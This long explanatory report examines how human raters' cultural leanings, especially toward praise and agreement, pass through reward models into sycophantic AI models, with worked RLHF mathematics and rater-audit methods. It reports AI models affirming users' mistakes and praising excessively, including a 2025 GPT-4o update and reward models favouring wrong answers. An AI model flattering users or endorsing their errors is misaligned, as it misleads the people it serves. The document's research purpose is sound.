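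People may dislike criticism more than they enjoy extra flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of an AI model: one told to be objective, one told to flatter mildly, one told to flatter strongly, and an ordinary version with no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly flattering version 8.7%. Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 each used one for feedback on emails they had written.

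Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. But they did not rate either flattering version significantly higher than the ordinary one. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly either. The ordinary version matched users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time in one test, so it may already be agreeable enough that more flattery adds little. With only about 50 people using each version in each study, Naveed and Fain could also have missed a modest preference for flattery.

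According to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, participants became more sceptical when a chatbot both changed its opinion to match theirs and complimented them heavily. When it changed its opinion without the compliments, they often thought it more authentic. Raters might therefore reject obvious flattery but still reward agreement without compliments, which is harder for an auditor to spot.

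### Opposite predictions about culture

Research on self-enhancement and research on social harmony suggest opposite cultural effects. If praise appeals to people because it matches their high opinion of themselves, Western raters should reward it more than East Asian raters, who self-enhance less in most questionnaires. A self-effacing rater might find praise false or embarrassing. But in the study by Gaertner, Sedikides and Cai, Chinese participants, like Americans, wanted praise from others, so people who seldom praise themselves may still enjoy being praised.

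The opposite prediction is based on harmony and "face", a person's standing in the eyes of others. Where open contradiction makes someone lose face, raters may find blunt correction rude and agreement polite. Du and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that collectivist settings encourage sycophancy as a sign of loyalty, while people in individualistic settings are more sensitive to whether praise is authentic. They also point out that face may matter less in conversations with AI, which usually have no audience.

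Both predictions could be right, because praising a user is different from agreeing with them. American raters might reward praise such as "You have a real head for numbers" more than Japanese raters do, while Japanese raters might be more reluctant to choose an answer that openly corrects the user.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how a norm of harmony could favour sycophancy. They trained copies of a small AI model on scores from AI judges whose instructions emphasised either a value or its opposite. The copy trained for social harmony agreed inappropriately 4.0 percentage points more often than the copy trained for the opposite value. But the harmony judges were instructed to favour answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong, and human raters who value harmony may not go that far.

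No published study appears to compare how people in different countries rate flattering AI answers. The nearest research is about companionship, and people may welcome a chatbot's company without wanting compliments from it. PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* describes two studies with 1,659 participants, including students in Canada and adults in China, Japan and the United States.

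Community Alignment provides weak evidence about whether raters reward agreement, but none about praise. In English, the shares of more and less agreeable choices differed by less than one percentage point. The totals imply a gap of about 1.8 points in the other languages combined. The difference between these gaps could easily be due to chance, and language is a poor guide to country. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also give separate figures for American raters on some kinds of claim. The table's figures are in percentage points, and a positive number means that preferred answers tended to be more agreeable.

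| User's claim | All raters | American raters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about facts | +4.1 | +3.4 |
| Correct, about the user's own actions or work | +3.1 | −1.3 |
| Disputed, about facts | +1.1 | −4.4 |
| Disputed, about morals or relationships | +3.3 | +5.0 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | −1.5 | −3.5 |

American raters favoured agreement less than the whole pool did in four of the five categories. When users made disputed claims about themselves, Americans preferred the less agreeable answer by 14.2 points, though this comes from only 267 comparisons. These figures don't support the idea that Americans especially like agreement. They are only weak evidence of the opposite, because the samples are small and raters in different countries may have seen different conversations.

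### An experiment that could decide between the predictions

A direct test would have to vary praise and agreement separately. Researchers could collect messages in which the user makes a mistake and write four answers to each. One would agree with the user and praise them, one would only agree, one would correct the mistake but praise the user's effort, and one would only correct the mistake. The answers should otherwise be as similar as possible. Raters in the United States, Japan and a third country such as Chile would choose between pairs of these answers in their own language. Some would judge replies to their own messages, and others would judge replies to a stranger's.

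To test how much raters want praise, researchers could have local writers compose compliments that are equally strong by local standards. They could also use literal translations to test how raters respond to a model that pays the same compliments everywhere. They would learn the most from using both.

Each rater would also estimate their own accuracy on questions with known answers and report how much they value harmony. If self-enhancement is the cause, Americans should choose praise more often, and so should the raters in every country who most overestimate themselves. Controlling for individual overestimation should then shrink the gap between countries. If valuing harmony is the cause, Japanese raters should choose agreement more often even without praise, and those who value harmony most should do so most often.

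The experiment would have to be large. If raters chose the answer with praise 60% of the time in one country and 55% in another, researchers would need about 1,500 independent choices in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The total would be higher if each rater judged many pairs, because 20 choices by the same person provide less information than one choice each by 20 people.

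### Letting the norm for praise vary

An auditor also needs a way to tell excessive praise from ordinary encouragement. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, define praise as excessive when an answer contains more of it than the situation warrants. An AI annotator finds the sentences that praise the user and scores the intensity of each from 0 to 1. These scores add up to the observed praise, $P$. The warranted praise, $W$, depends on the quality of the user's contribution, $V$, and the quality one would expect from that user, $E$. The excess, $X$, is the difference between observed and warranted praise, or zero if the answer contains less praise than it should:

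$$W = \frac{\alpha}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1(V-E))}}, \qquad X = \max(0,\ P-W).$$

$\alpha$ sets the upper limit on warranted praise. A higher $\beta_0$ allows more praise for someone who performs exactly as expected, and a higher $\beta_1$ allows more for someone who exceeds expectations. The full measure calculates excess praise separately for the person, their effort or reasoning, and the result, then adds the three with adjustable weights. Excess praise like "You are brilliant" can therefore count more heavily than excess praise like "You worked through this carefully".

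Suppose a heating engineer and a 12-year-old both calculate a house's heat loss correctly, so that $V=1$. The expected quality is 0.95 for the engineer and 0.3 for the child, and both receive an answer with 0.6 units of praise. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta_1=3$ and $\beta_0=-1$, the engineer's work warrants 0.30 units and the child's 0.75, so the praise is excessive for the engineer but acceptable for the child. In a culture that praises more sparingly, $\beta_0$ might be −2. The warranted amounts then fall to 0.14 and 0.52, and the same praise is slightly excessive for the child too.

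Vennemeyer and colleagues estimated the parameters from 1,000 answers that two of them had labelled as containing warranted or excessive praise. On held-out labelled answers, the measure ranked an excessive answer above an acceptable one 91.9% of the time, compared with 70.0% for GPT-5.4 acting as a judge on its own. By this measure, excessive praise varied greatly with the subject of the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of answers about moral reasoning but in only 1.3% of answers to economics questions.

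Researchers could have people in another country label the same kind of answers and estimate new parameters from their labels, but nobody seems to have done this yet. The only outside check came from two experienced American schoolteachers, whose agreement with the original labels averaged 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People differ over how much praise is too much even within the United States, so an auditor would need many more than two annotators per country to estimate a local norm.

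New parameters would change how much praise the measure allows, but not what it counts as praise. The researchers checked the AI annotator against their own judgments, so it might miss an indirect compliment that Japanese readers would recognise. The measure also ignores cases where an answer contains less praise than the norm. To find out whether raters in one country reject answers because they seem cold, an auditor would have to look at $P-W$ itself, including its negative values.

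## How a bias in some raters' labels reaches the trained model

If raters in one country choose affirming answers more often than raters elsewhere, the effect on the trained model depends on the rating form, the mix of raters and how strongly the developer optimises the model. The mathematics of these steps is fairly well understood, and researchers have tested the later ones on real models. Nobody has traced a difference between countries through all of them, so the worked examples here use invented numbers.

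### Offset, stretch and liking

A user has miscalculated a house's heat loss. Answer A confirms the result, and answer B corrects it. A simple model of a rater's score on a scale from 0 to 10 is

$$s = 5 + o + k\,(q + \ell f).$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the answer, measured from the middle of the scale, and $f$ is 1 if the answer affirms the user's mistake and 0 if it doesn't. The other three terms describe the rater. The offset, $o$, is how generous or severe they are towards every answer. The stretch, $k$, is how widely they spread their scores. The liking, $\ell$, is the extra credit they give for affirmation. In the table, A has a quality of −1 and B a quality of +1.

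| Rater | Offset | Stretch | Liking | Score for A | Score for B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| Generous | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Emphatic | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 | +4 |
| Fond of affirmation | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 6 | −1 |

A choice between the two answers depends only on the last column, which is

$$s_B - s_A = k\,\big[(q_B - q_A) + \ell\,(f_B - f_A)\big].$$

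The offset has disappeared, so a rater's general generosity or severity cannot affect the choice.

The stretch can't change which answer gets the higher score, but some of it will show up on a form with options such as "much better" and "slightly better". It can also affect how consistently a rater chooses. If the Bradley–Terry formula applies to each rater's own scores, the plain rater picks B 88% of the time and the emphatic rater 98%, so the emphatic rater's choices push the fitted rewards further apart. This happens only if the emphatic rater perceives a larger difference between the answers. A rater who merely tends to write extreme numbers will choose no more consistently than anyone else.

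The fourth rater's liking for A is not reduced, so they choose it despite its lower quality. In a dataset that stores only the winner, their label is identical to one from a rater who thinks the user's calculation is correct.

Self-enhancement could plausibly affect more than one of these terms. Raters who trust their own judgment may use the ends of the scale, producing stretch, and raters who enjoy hearing their own views confirmed may have a liking for affirmation. Asking raters to choose between responses instead of scoring them would remove much of the stretch but would not reduce the liking for affirmation.

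Numerical scores pooled across raters keep all three terms. Offsets matter whenever raters see different answers, as with the severe and lenient raters described earlier. Stretch matters even if everyone scores both answers. If one emphatic rater prefers B by 4 points and three raters who like affirmation prefer A by 1 point each, B has the higher average, but A would win a vote three to one. Neither result is obviously right, since a 4-point difference may reflect a strong opinion or only a habit of giving extreme scores.

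Scores are still useful because they keep information that choices lose, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends collecting several kinds of feedback. An auditor with both scores and choices can use the scores to study the raters and the choices to train the model.

### Why more labels don't remove a shared leaning

Errors that are independent across raters, such as misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button, average out over many labels. If raters are evenly split on a pair of answers, the share choosing A will typically differ from 50% by about 5 percentage points in 100 independent labels and by about half a point in 10,000. Differences in how much raters like affirmation also largely cancel, provided that some raters dislike it about as much as others enjoy it.

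A leaning that many raters share does not cancel. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* models a pool in which a fraction $g$ of the labels come from people whose probability of choosing A is higher by $\delta$. If the probability would otherwise be $p_0$, the pool's is

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + g\,\delta.$$

The formula does not include the number of labels, so the size of the pool does not change the shift. If 20% of labels come from raters who are 15 points more likely to choose A, A's share of the labels rises by 3 points. Chance would hide that shift in 100 labels, but in 10,000 it is six times the typical sampling error, so collecting more data makes the reward model learn the bias more reliably. The formula was originally meant to describe raters under stress, but the arithmetic is the same for a bias that varies with culture.

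Raters in one office may also give similar answers because they had the same trainer or read the same instructions, so their labels contain less information than those of the same number of independent raters. If teams have $n$ members whose answers correlate at $\rho$, the effective number of raters is the real number divided by $1+(n-1)\rho$. Nobody has measured this correlation among raters of AI answers, but if it were 0.1, a thousand raters in teams of 200, giving one label each, would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the size of a shared bias, but it makes the bias much harder to estimate. Comparing one such team in Japan with one in Canada would be like comparing two groups of about ten independent raters.

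### When training amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when a bias towards agreement makes a trained model more sycophantic. They begin with a base model that already affirms some users' mistakes and a reward model that scores its answers. Training makes high-reward answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the model from moving too far from the base model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of an answer with reward $r$ by $e^{\beta r}$, where $\beta$ is the optimisation strength, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

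The share of affirming answers then changes by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,\ e^{\beta r})}{Z},$$

where $A$ is 1 for an affirming answer and 0 for a correcting one, and $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's answers. The covariance, Cov, is positive if affirming answers tend to have higher values of $e^{\beta r}$ than correcting ones. Training therefore increases sycophancy when affirming answers are over-represented among the answers with the highest rewards. The effect is small if the base model nearly always corrects the mistake, because there are few affirming answers to amplify.

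With weak optimisation, the condition reduces to the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of affirming answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. Sycophancy rises if the gap is positive. Stronger optimisation can reverse this effect because it gives more weight to rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose every affirming answer has a reward of 1, while 99 in 100 correcting answers have a reward of 0 and the other has a reward of 5. The affirming answers have the higher average, and training at strength 1 makes the model affirm more often. At strength 2, the rare corrections with a reward of 5 outweigh the affirming answers, and training makes the model affirm less often.

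The last step goes back to the labels. Only mixed pairs, in which one answer affirms the user and the other corrects them, directly compare the two kinds of answer. If $P$ is the probability that raters choose the affirming answer in such a pair, the mixed-pair bias statistic is

$$B = \text{average of } \ln\frac{P}{1-P} \text{ over the mixed pairs.}$$

If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters' choices exactly, $B$ equals the mean reward gap. A positive $B$ in the labels then means that the reward model will favour agreement.

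How often affirming answers win is an unreliable guide to $B$. Suppose raters choose the affirming answer 60% of the time in 90% of mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the other 10%, where the mistake is dangerous. Affirming answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but $B$ is about −0.09 and the reward model will slightly favour correction. Balancing the topics in a dataset doesn't guarantee a neutral reward model either, because the bias is towards whatever the user believes, so $B$ can be positive for people on both sides of the same dispute.

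When two groups of raters disagree, the Bradley–Terry formula generally won't fit their combined choices, even if it fits each group's choices separately. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with enough data and a flexible reward model, training then ranks each answer by its average chance of beating another answer drawn from the same set. This resembles the Borda count, a voting rule that favours widely acceptable candidates over divisive ones. An answer's reward therefore depends partly on which other answers it was compared with.

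As a result, $B$ and the reward gap can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four answers in which $B$ is 0.32, but the affirming answers receive 0.07 less reward on average. They also proved that this can't happen if $B$ is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. For example, any $B$ above 0.125 guarantees a positive gap if all real and predicted choice probabilities on mixed pairs lie between 20% and 80% and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average.

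### Tests on existing reward models

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took quiz questions and added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer, for example that muscle can turn into fat if you stop exercising. In others, the user challenged the model's earlier answer by asking "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to correct the user. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

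Affirming answers had a higher average reward than corrective ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Some of the reward for agreement may have been for style, because instructions to support the user could make answers sound warmer or more certain.

The three reward models were small and fairly old, but newer ones have a similar problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions that each could judge correctly when the user gave no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. The model that led a standard ranking at the time did so in 31% of cases.

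Shapira and colleagues then checked whether the reward gap predicts behaviour. They used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, so a larger N means stronger optimisation. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where affirming answers had the higher average reward, and less sycophantic on the other prompts. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than it had been before that training.

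These results are good evidence that a bias in the reward affects the model's behaviour. Only the proofs show that a bias in the labels affects the reward, because Shapira and colleagues did not calculate $B$ from real raters' choices or compare raters from different countries.

### Two rater pools, two models

An invented example shows how much the make-up of a rater pool could matter. Raters in group A choose the affirming answer in 65% of mixed pairs, while raters in group B choose it in 50%. The 65% is not extreme, since raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable answer in 59% of comparisons without a tie, although the user was often right.

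If group A supplies 80% of the labels, the pool chooses the affirming answer with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.65 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.62,$$

and the fitted reward gap is $\ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49$. If group A supplies only 20% of the labels, the probability is 0.53 and the gap is 0.12.

Suppose that the base model affirms the user's mistake with probability $p = 0.3$, and call the reward gap $\Delta$. The trained model then affirms it with probability

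$$\frac{p\,e^{\beta\Delta}}{p\,e^{\beta\Delta} + 1 - p}.$$

At optimisation strength 2, the model from the first pool affirms the mistake 53% of the time, compared with 35% for the model from the second pool. The table also gives results for other strengths.

| Share of labels from group A | Reward gap | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.49 | 41% | 53% | 83% |
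| 20% | 0.12 | 33% | 35% | 44% |

The two pools differ by only 9 percentage points in how often they choose affirmation, but their models differ by 18 points at strength 2 and by 39 at strength 5. A company could change its model in this way by moving its labelling work to another country, even if it kept the same instructions. The gap also depends on how often the base model affirms the mistake. If that rate were only 5%, the two models at strength 2 would affirm it 12% and 6% of the time.

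For simplicity, the calculation assumes that all affirming answers have one reward and all correcting answers another. It also assumes that each pair goes to a random member of the pool, that there are enough labels for chance not to matter, that the reward model fits the choices exactly, and that training reaches its theoretical optimum. Real reward models learn from many kinds of prompt at once, and developers usually add other reward signals, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. The strengths are also arbitrary, because their effect depends on the units of the reward.

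Reducing several raters' labels to a majority vote before training, which Halpern and colleagues say many prominent projects do, would widen the difference. Majority voting removes stray errors, but it also strengthens a mild leaning that raters share. If five raters drawn at random from the pool judged each pair, the affirming answer would win the vote 72% of the time in the first pool and 56% in the second. At strength 2, the trained models would affirm the mistake 73% and 40% of the time, respectively.

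### A penalty for agreeing with false claims

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim by the user:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda A.$$

They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic than the base model. In the example, this penalty equals the reward gap, so $\lambda$ is 0.49 for the first pool and 0.12 for the second, and both models return to affirming the mistake 30% of the time. Of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the base model, the result is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so in theory the penalty should disturb the other benefits of training as little as possible.

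A penalty tuned for one pool may not suit another. With a penalty of 0.12, a model trained on the first pool's labels would still affirm the mistake 47% of the time at strength 2. A developer who changes the mix of countries in the pool would need to measure the gap again.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their version of the penalty, but there is evidence for the general idea. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a small classifier to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its score from the reward. They had a chatbot comment on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. When they used the ordinary reward to pick the best of up to 32 comments, the chosen comments followed the user's opinion more closely as the number of candidates grew. With the corrected reward, they followed it less. Papadatos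 and Freedman left for later research whether the correction harms other qualities of the comments.

OpenAI used a related method to train GPT-5, scoring answers for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new reward signal may not account for the whole improvement.

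The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement and a way to tell which claims are false. An answer can endorse a mistake indirectly, for example by mentioning only the facts that support it. Optimisation also tends to favour answers whose agreement the detector misses, because they keep their full reward. Cultural differences may add another difficulty, since a detector developed on blunt English corrections might misclassify a polite, indirect correction as agreement.

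Fein and colleagues tried to remove the part of a reward model's internal activity that corresponds to agreeing with the user, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right answers or causing other problems. This doesn't contradict the results on poems, because removing part of a model's activity is different from subtracting a penalty. But it suggests that reward models don't neatly separate flattery from justified agreement, and that a detector relying on their internal activity could confuse the two.

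Even a perfect penalty of this kind would leave some sycophancy, because it only brings the model back to the base model's rate, 30% in the example. It also applies only to false claims, so it would not penalise excessive praise for a correct calculation.

### Separating the author from the rater

Developers could also have someone other than the author of a prompt judge the answers. Whether this would help depends on why raters favour answers that agree with the prompt. One possible reason is self-agreement, in which raters choose the answer that matches their own belief. This should be strongest among raters who wrote the prompt, because they will usually share any mistake in it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the same people write the prompts and judge the answers.

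An incident at OpenAI fits the conjecture. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give to answers to their own messages. The company thinks these ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy. But it changed several things at once and did not compare users' ratings with those of independent raters, so the incident does not test the conjecture.

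Cheng and colleagues, however, found that affirmation raised the rated quality of answers by about 9% both in an experiment with imagined conflicts and in one with participants' own. Self-agreement should produce a larger increase for people's own conflicts. The comparison is indirect, because participants put themselves in the user's place even when the conflict was imagined. Some labelling projects also ask raters to put themselves in the user's place, which could bring back some of the bias that a separate rater is meant to remove.

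Raters may also favour agreement because it seems kind or saves the user from embarrassment, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. A separate rater who values harmony could still choose the affirming answer for a stranger's sake. Separating authors from raters should reduce the effect of self-enhancement if it works mainly by making people attached to their own opinions, but it may change little if cultural differences come mainly from politeness norms.

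A separate rater from the same country may share the author's mistake. If most people in a country believe heat pumps don't work in frost, a second rater there will often believe it too and choose the answer that confirms it. Assigning raters who know the subject would help more than simply assigning a different person.

Independent raters have to guess what a prompt's author wanted to find out, which matters most for personal advice. Paid raters are also expensive. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting preferences from the people who use AI models, because this is cheaper and easier to expand. If the conjecture is right, these users' labels would be more sycophantic. Filtering out careless users would not help, since an attentive user can sincerely prefer an answer that confirms their mistake.

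## Testing a dataset for rater differences and correcting them

An auditor can look for these biases in an existing dataset only if the project recorded who gave each label and had raters in different countries judge some of the same answers. A gap between Canadian and Japanese raters could come from careless work, different habits in using a scale or different readings of the word "helpful". An auditor who doesn't check these simpler explanations first may wrongly attribute the gap to self-enhancement.

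### The records an audit needs

| Record | What it lets the auditor do |
|---|---|
| A code for each rater | Tell one person's habits from a national pattern |
| Country, first language and language of the task | Tell the effect of country from that of working in a second language |
| Answers that raters in every country judge | Compare raters on the same material |
| Answers that the same person judges twice | Measure how stable the labels are |
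| A separate measure of self-enhancement | Test whether raters' views of themselves predict their labels |

Rater codes matter because individuals can differ far more than countries do. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), a study of how people around the world rate offensive language, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. Without codes, an auditor could mistake the habits of a few prolific raters for a national trait.

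If Canadians judge only English answers and Japanese raters judge only Japanese ones, a difference in scores could come from the raters or from the answers, and more data of the same kind won't show which. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, recommend three to five ratings per answer, but warn that this isn't enough if some groups of raters never see the same material. A project can translate a set of answers so that both groups judge the same material, though this may change their tone. Bilingual raters who judge both the English and Japanese answers can also connect the two sets of scores, but they may not be typical of either country.

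Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5–8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. If five raters each judge 2,000 items at 50 cents per item, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Many widely used preference datasets contain no repeats, so their buyers can't run this check.

The project should measure self-enhancement before labelling begins, since weeks of reading flattering answers might raise it. Every rater should take the test, because people who skip a voluntary questionnaire may differ from those who complete it. In the study by Beck and colleagues, more than half of the raters did not answer the survey about attitudes to AI.

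### Whether raters agree with themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for cases in which one person had scored nearly the same material twice. In PRISM, people from many countries score chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, people rate how harmful it would be to answer a request. The researchers called a pair of scores inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, which was true of 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version.

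The PRISM figure depends heavily on how the pairs are chosen. A wider search in the same paper found 43,933 pairs, and 54.9% of them were inconsistent. That search appears to match the prompts without requiring the same answer, and a careful rater has good reason to score different answers differently, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

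Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure to study the consequences. They compared how much each PluriHarms rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, which helps explain why dropping inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts. But a rater who distinguishes carefully between mild and serious threats to privacy will also give varied scores within that theme, so the measure may count some good judgment as inconsistency.

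Age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological traits barely predicted which of the 97 PluriHarms raters analysed were inconsistent, so simple screening by those traits would not find them. The published analysis did not include country or self-enhancement as predictors, but an auditor with foil scores could add both.

Repeats are more useful for comparing countries than for judging individuals. A rater who changes their choice on 20% of repeated pairs in the long run could easily do so on anywhere from one to seven pairs in a set of 20. Repeats also don't detect bias. Someone who always prefers the answer that affirms the user will pass every repeat test, as will someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

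### Habits of using the scale

Three response styles are common. Extreme responding means favoring the ends of a scale, midpoint use means favoring the middle, and agreement bias means tending to say yes or give high ratings whatever the question. Chen, Lee and Stevenson reported in 1995 that American students used the ends of rating scales more than East Asian students, who used the midpoint more.

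An auditor can calculate each rater's average score and the share of their scores at the ends and in the middle of the scale. These numbers are evidence of a rater's scoring habits only if the raters judged similar material. As *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) points out, a rater with an unusually high average may have received unusually good items.

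In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by drawing clips from the same collection in every country. They asked 361 people in Argentina, Italy and Japan to rate AI-generated music on 12 qualities, including sweet, bitter, happy and cold. The Japanese ratings averaged 2.69 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.98 in Argentina and 1.97 in Italy. Only 26% of the Japanese ratings were a 1 or a 5, compared with 48% in Argentina and 47% in Italy.

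Part of the higher Japanese average, which looks like agreement bias, may instead come from a reluctance to use the bottom of the scale. Because the averages in Argentina and Italy were below 2, at least three-quarters of the extreme ratings there must have been 1s. If the Japanese participants chose 3 whenever they avoided a 1, this would have raised their average by about 0.4, more than half of the gap. The groups also differed in average age (27 in Japan and 42 in Argentina), so nationality may not fully explain the gap.

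Spanio and colleagues then standardised each person's ratings by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. This necessarily removed the difference in overall level between the countries, because it gives every participant an average of zero. The researchers attribute much of the original gap to scale use, but the difference would also have disappeared if the Japanese listeners had really heard more sweetness, sadness and cold in the music.

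The differences that remained are more informative. Listeners in Italy and Japan mostly described rough, dissonant clips as sour, while those in Argentina described them as bitter. A general habit of giving high or central scores can't produce that pattern.

Response styles can also affect comparisons if raters grade how strongly they prefer one option. On a slider between two clips, Argentine and Italian participants slightly preferred the model that the researchers had tuned to express tastes, while Japanese participants showed no preference. The Japanese participants may have had no preference, or a tendency to choose the midpoint may have hidden a weak one. An auditor of preference data should therefore check how often raters in each country choose "slightly better" or a tie before concluding that raters in some countries care less about the difference.

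### Local standards and anchoring vignettes

People often judge themselves against those around them. This reference-group effect can hide or even reverse a difference between countries. Suppose two raters each label 70% of items correctly, but the average is 80% in the first rater's country and 60% in the second's. If they are asked whether they are good at the work, the first may say "not very" and the second "yes", even though they are equally accurate and neither is being modest or boastful by local standards.

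Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of invented people, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. These ratings show what standard each respondent applies. A recruitment form might describe someone who has read one article about heat pumps, someone who has installed one at home and someone who repairs them for a living. One applicant rates these people 2, 3 and 5 for expertise and themselves 4. Another rates them 1, 2 and 4 and themselves 3. The first applicant has the higher self-rating, but both place themselves between the home installer and the professional, so their self-ratings differ only because they use the scale differently.

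The method assumes that everyone understands the vignettes in the same way and that people judge themselves by the same standard as others. Self-effacing people may break the second assumption by rating themselves strictly and the people in the vignettes generously. This is a problem when measuring real expertise but useful when measuring self-enhancement, because the vignettes correct for a person's general tendency to rate high or low while preserving the difference between how they rate themselves and others.

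National corrections can be too coarse. *Heterogenita ve způsobu odpovídání na dotazníkové položky u českých žáků v PISA* (2022), a study of Czech 15-year-olds, used vignettes alongside tests for agreement bias and overclaiming. Students' ratings of the same description of a teacher with poor control of a class differed noticeably by region, type of school and gender. An auditor should check vignette ratings within each country before treating its raters as one group.

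Projects can use the same idea for AI answers by having every rater score the same few answers, ranging in quality from poor to excellent. A rater's score of 6 is then easier to interpret if the auditor knows that the rater gave the poor answer a 5.

### Whether the question means the same thing everywhere

Measurement invariance is the property that a question measures the same thing in the same way in every group. In Meredith's standard definition from 1993,

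$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi).$$

Here $X$ is the score, $\xi$ is the quality that the question is meant to measure, $g$ is the rater's group and $F$ gives the probability of each possible score. The equation means that for answers of equal quality, the rater's country should not help predict the score.

Real data seldom meet a condition this strict, but weaker versions still allow some comparisons. If raters in different countries spread their scores equally widely (the same stretch) but some score more generously (a different offset), an auditor can compare how far raters in each country place answer B above answer A, but not their average scores. If the stretch also differs, the auditor can't compare those gaps either. And if raters in one country give extra credit for affirmation, their scores measure affirmation as well as quality.

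To test this, the auditor needs ratings of each answer on several criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and tone. Factor analysis, which finds ratings that tend to rise and fall together, can then show whether the criteria form the same groups in each country. In the music study, the groups differed. "Salty" went with "sweet" and "happy" in Argentina but with "bitter" and "surprise" in Japan. The three pairs of countries scored between 0.46 and 0.78 on an index where 1 means identical groupings and researchers usually require 0.95 to call them equivalent. The analysis was exploratory, but results that far below the threshold are a reason not to pool the scores.

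A numerical correction can't fix ratings from people who understood the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they reach their judgments, and replacing broad words such as "helpful" with narrower ones such as "accurate" or "complete". Raters then have to judge the answers again, so this problem is the most expensive one to discover late.

### Estimating severity with a many-facet Rasch model

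If the question works similarly in each country, the auditor can estimate rater severity, which is how harshly each person scores compared with others judging the same material. For example, two raters might score the same three answers. The first gives 8, 7 and 6, and the second gives 6, 5 and 4, so the second is 2 points more severe. The first rater alone then gives answer X a 7, and the second alone gives answer Y a 6. X is ahead on raw scores, but subtracting 1 point from the lenient rater's score and adding 1 to the severe rater's puts Y ahead, 7 to 6.

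The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, does this for many raters at once. It also avoids assuming that every step on the scale is the same size. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use,

$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}.$$

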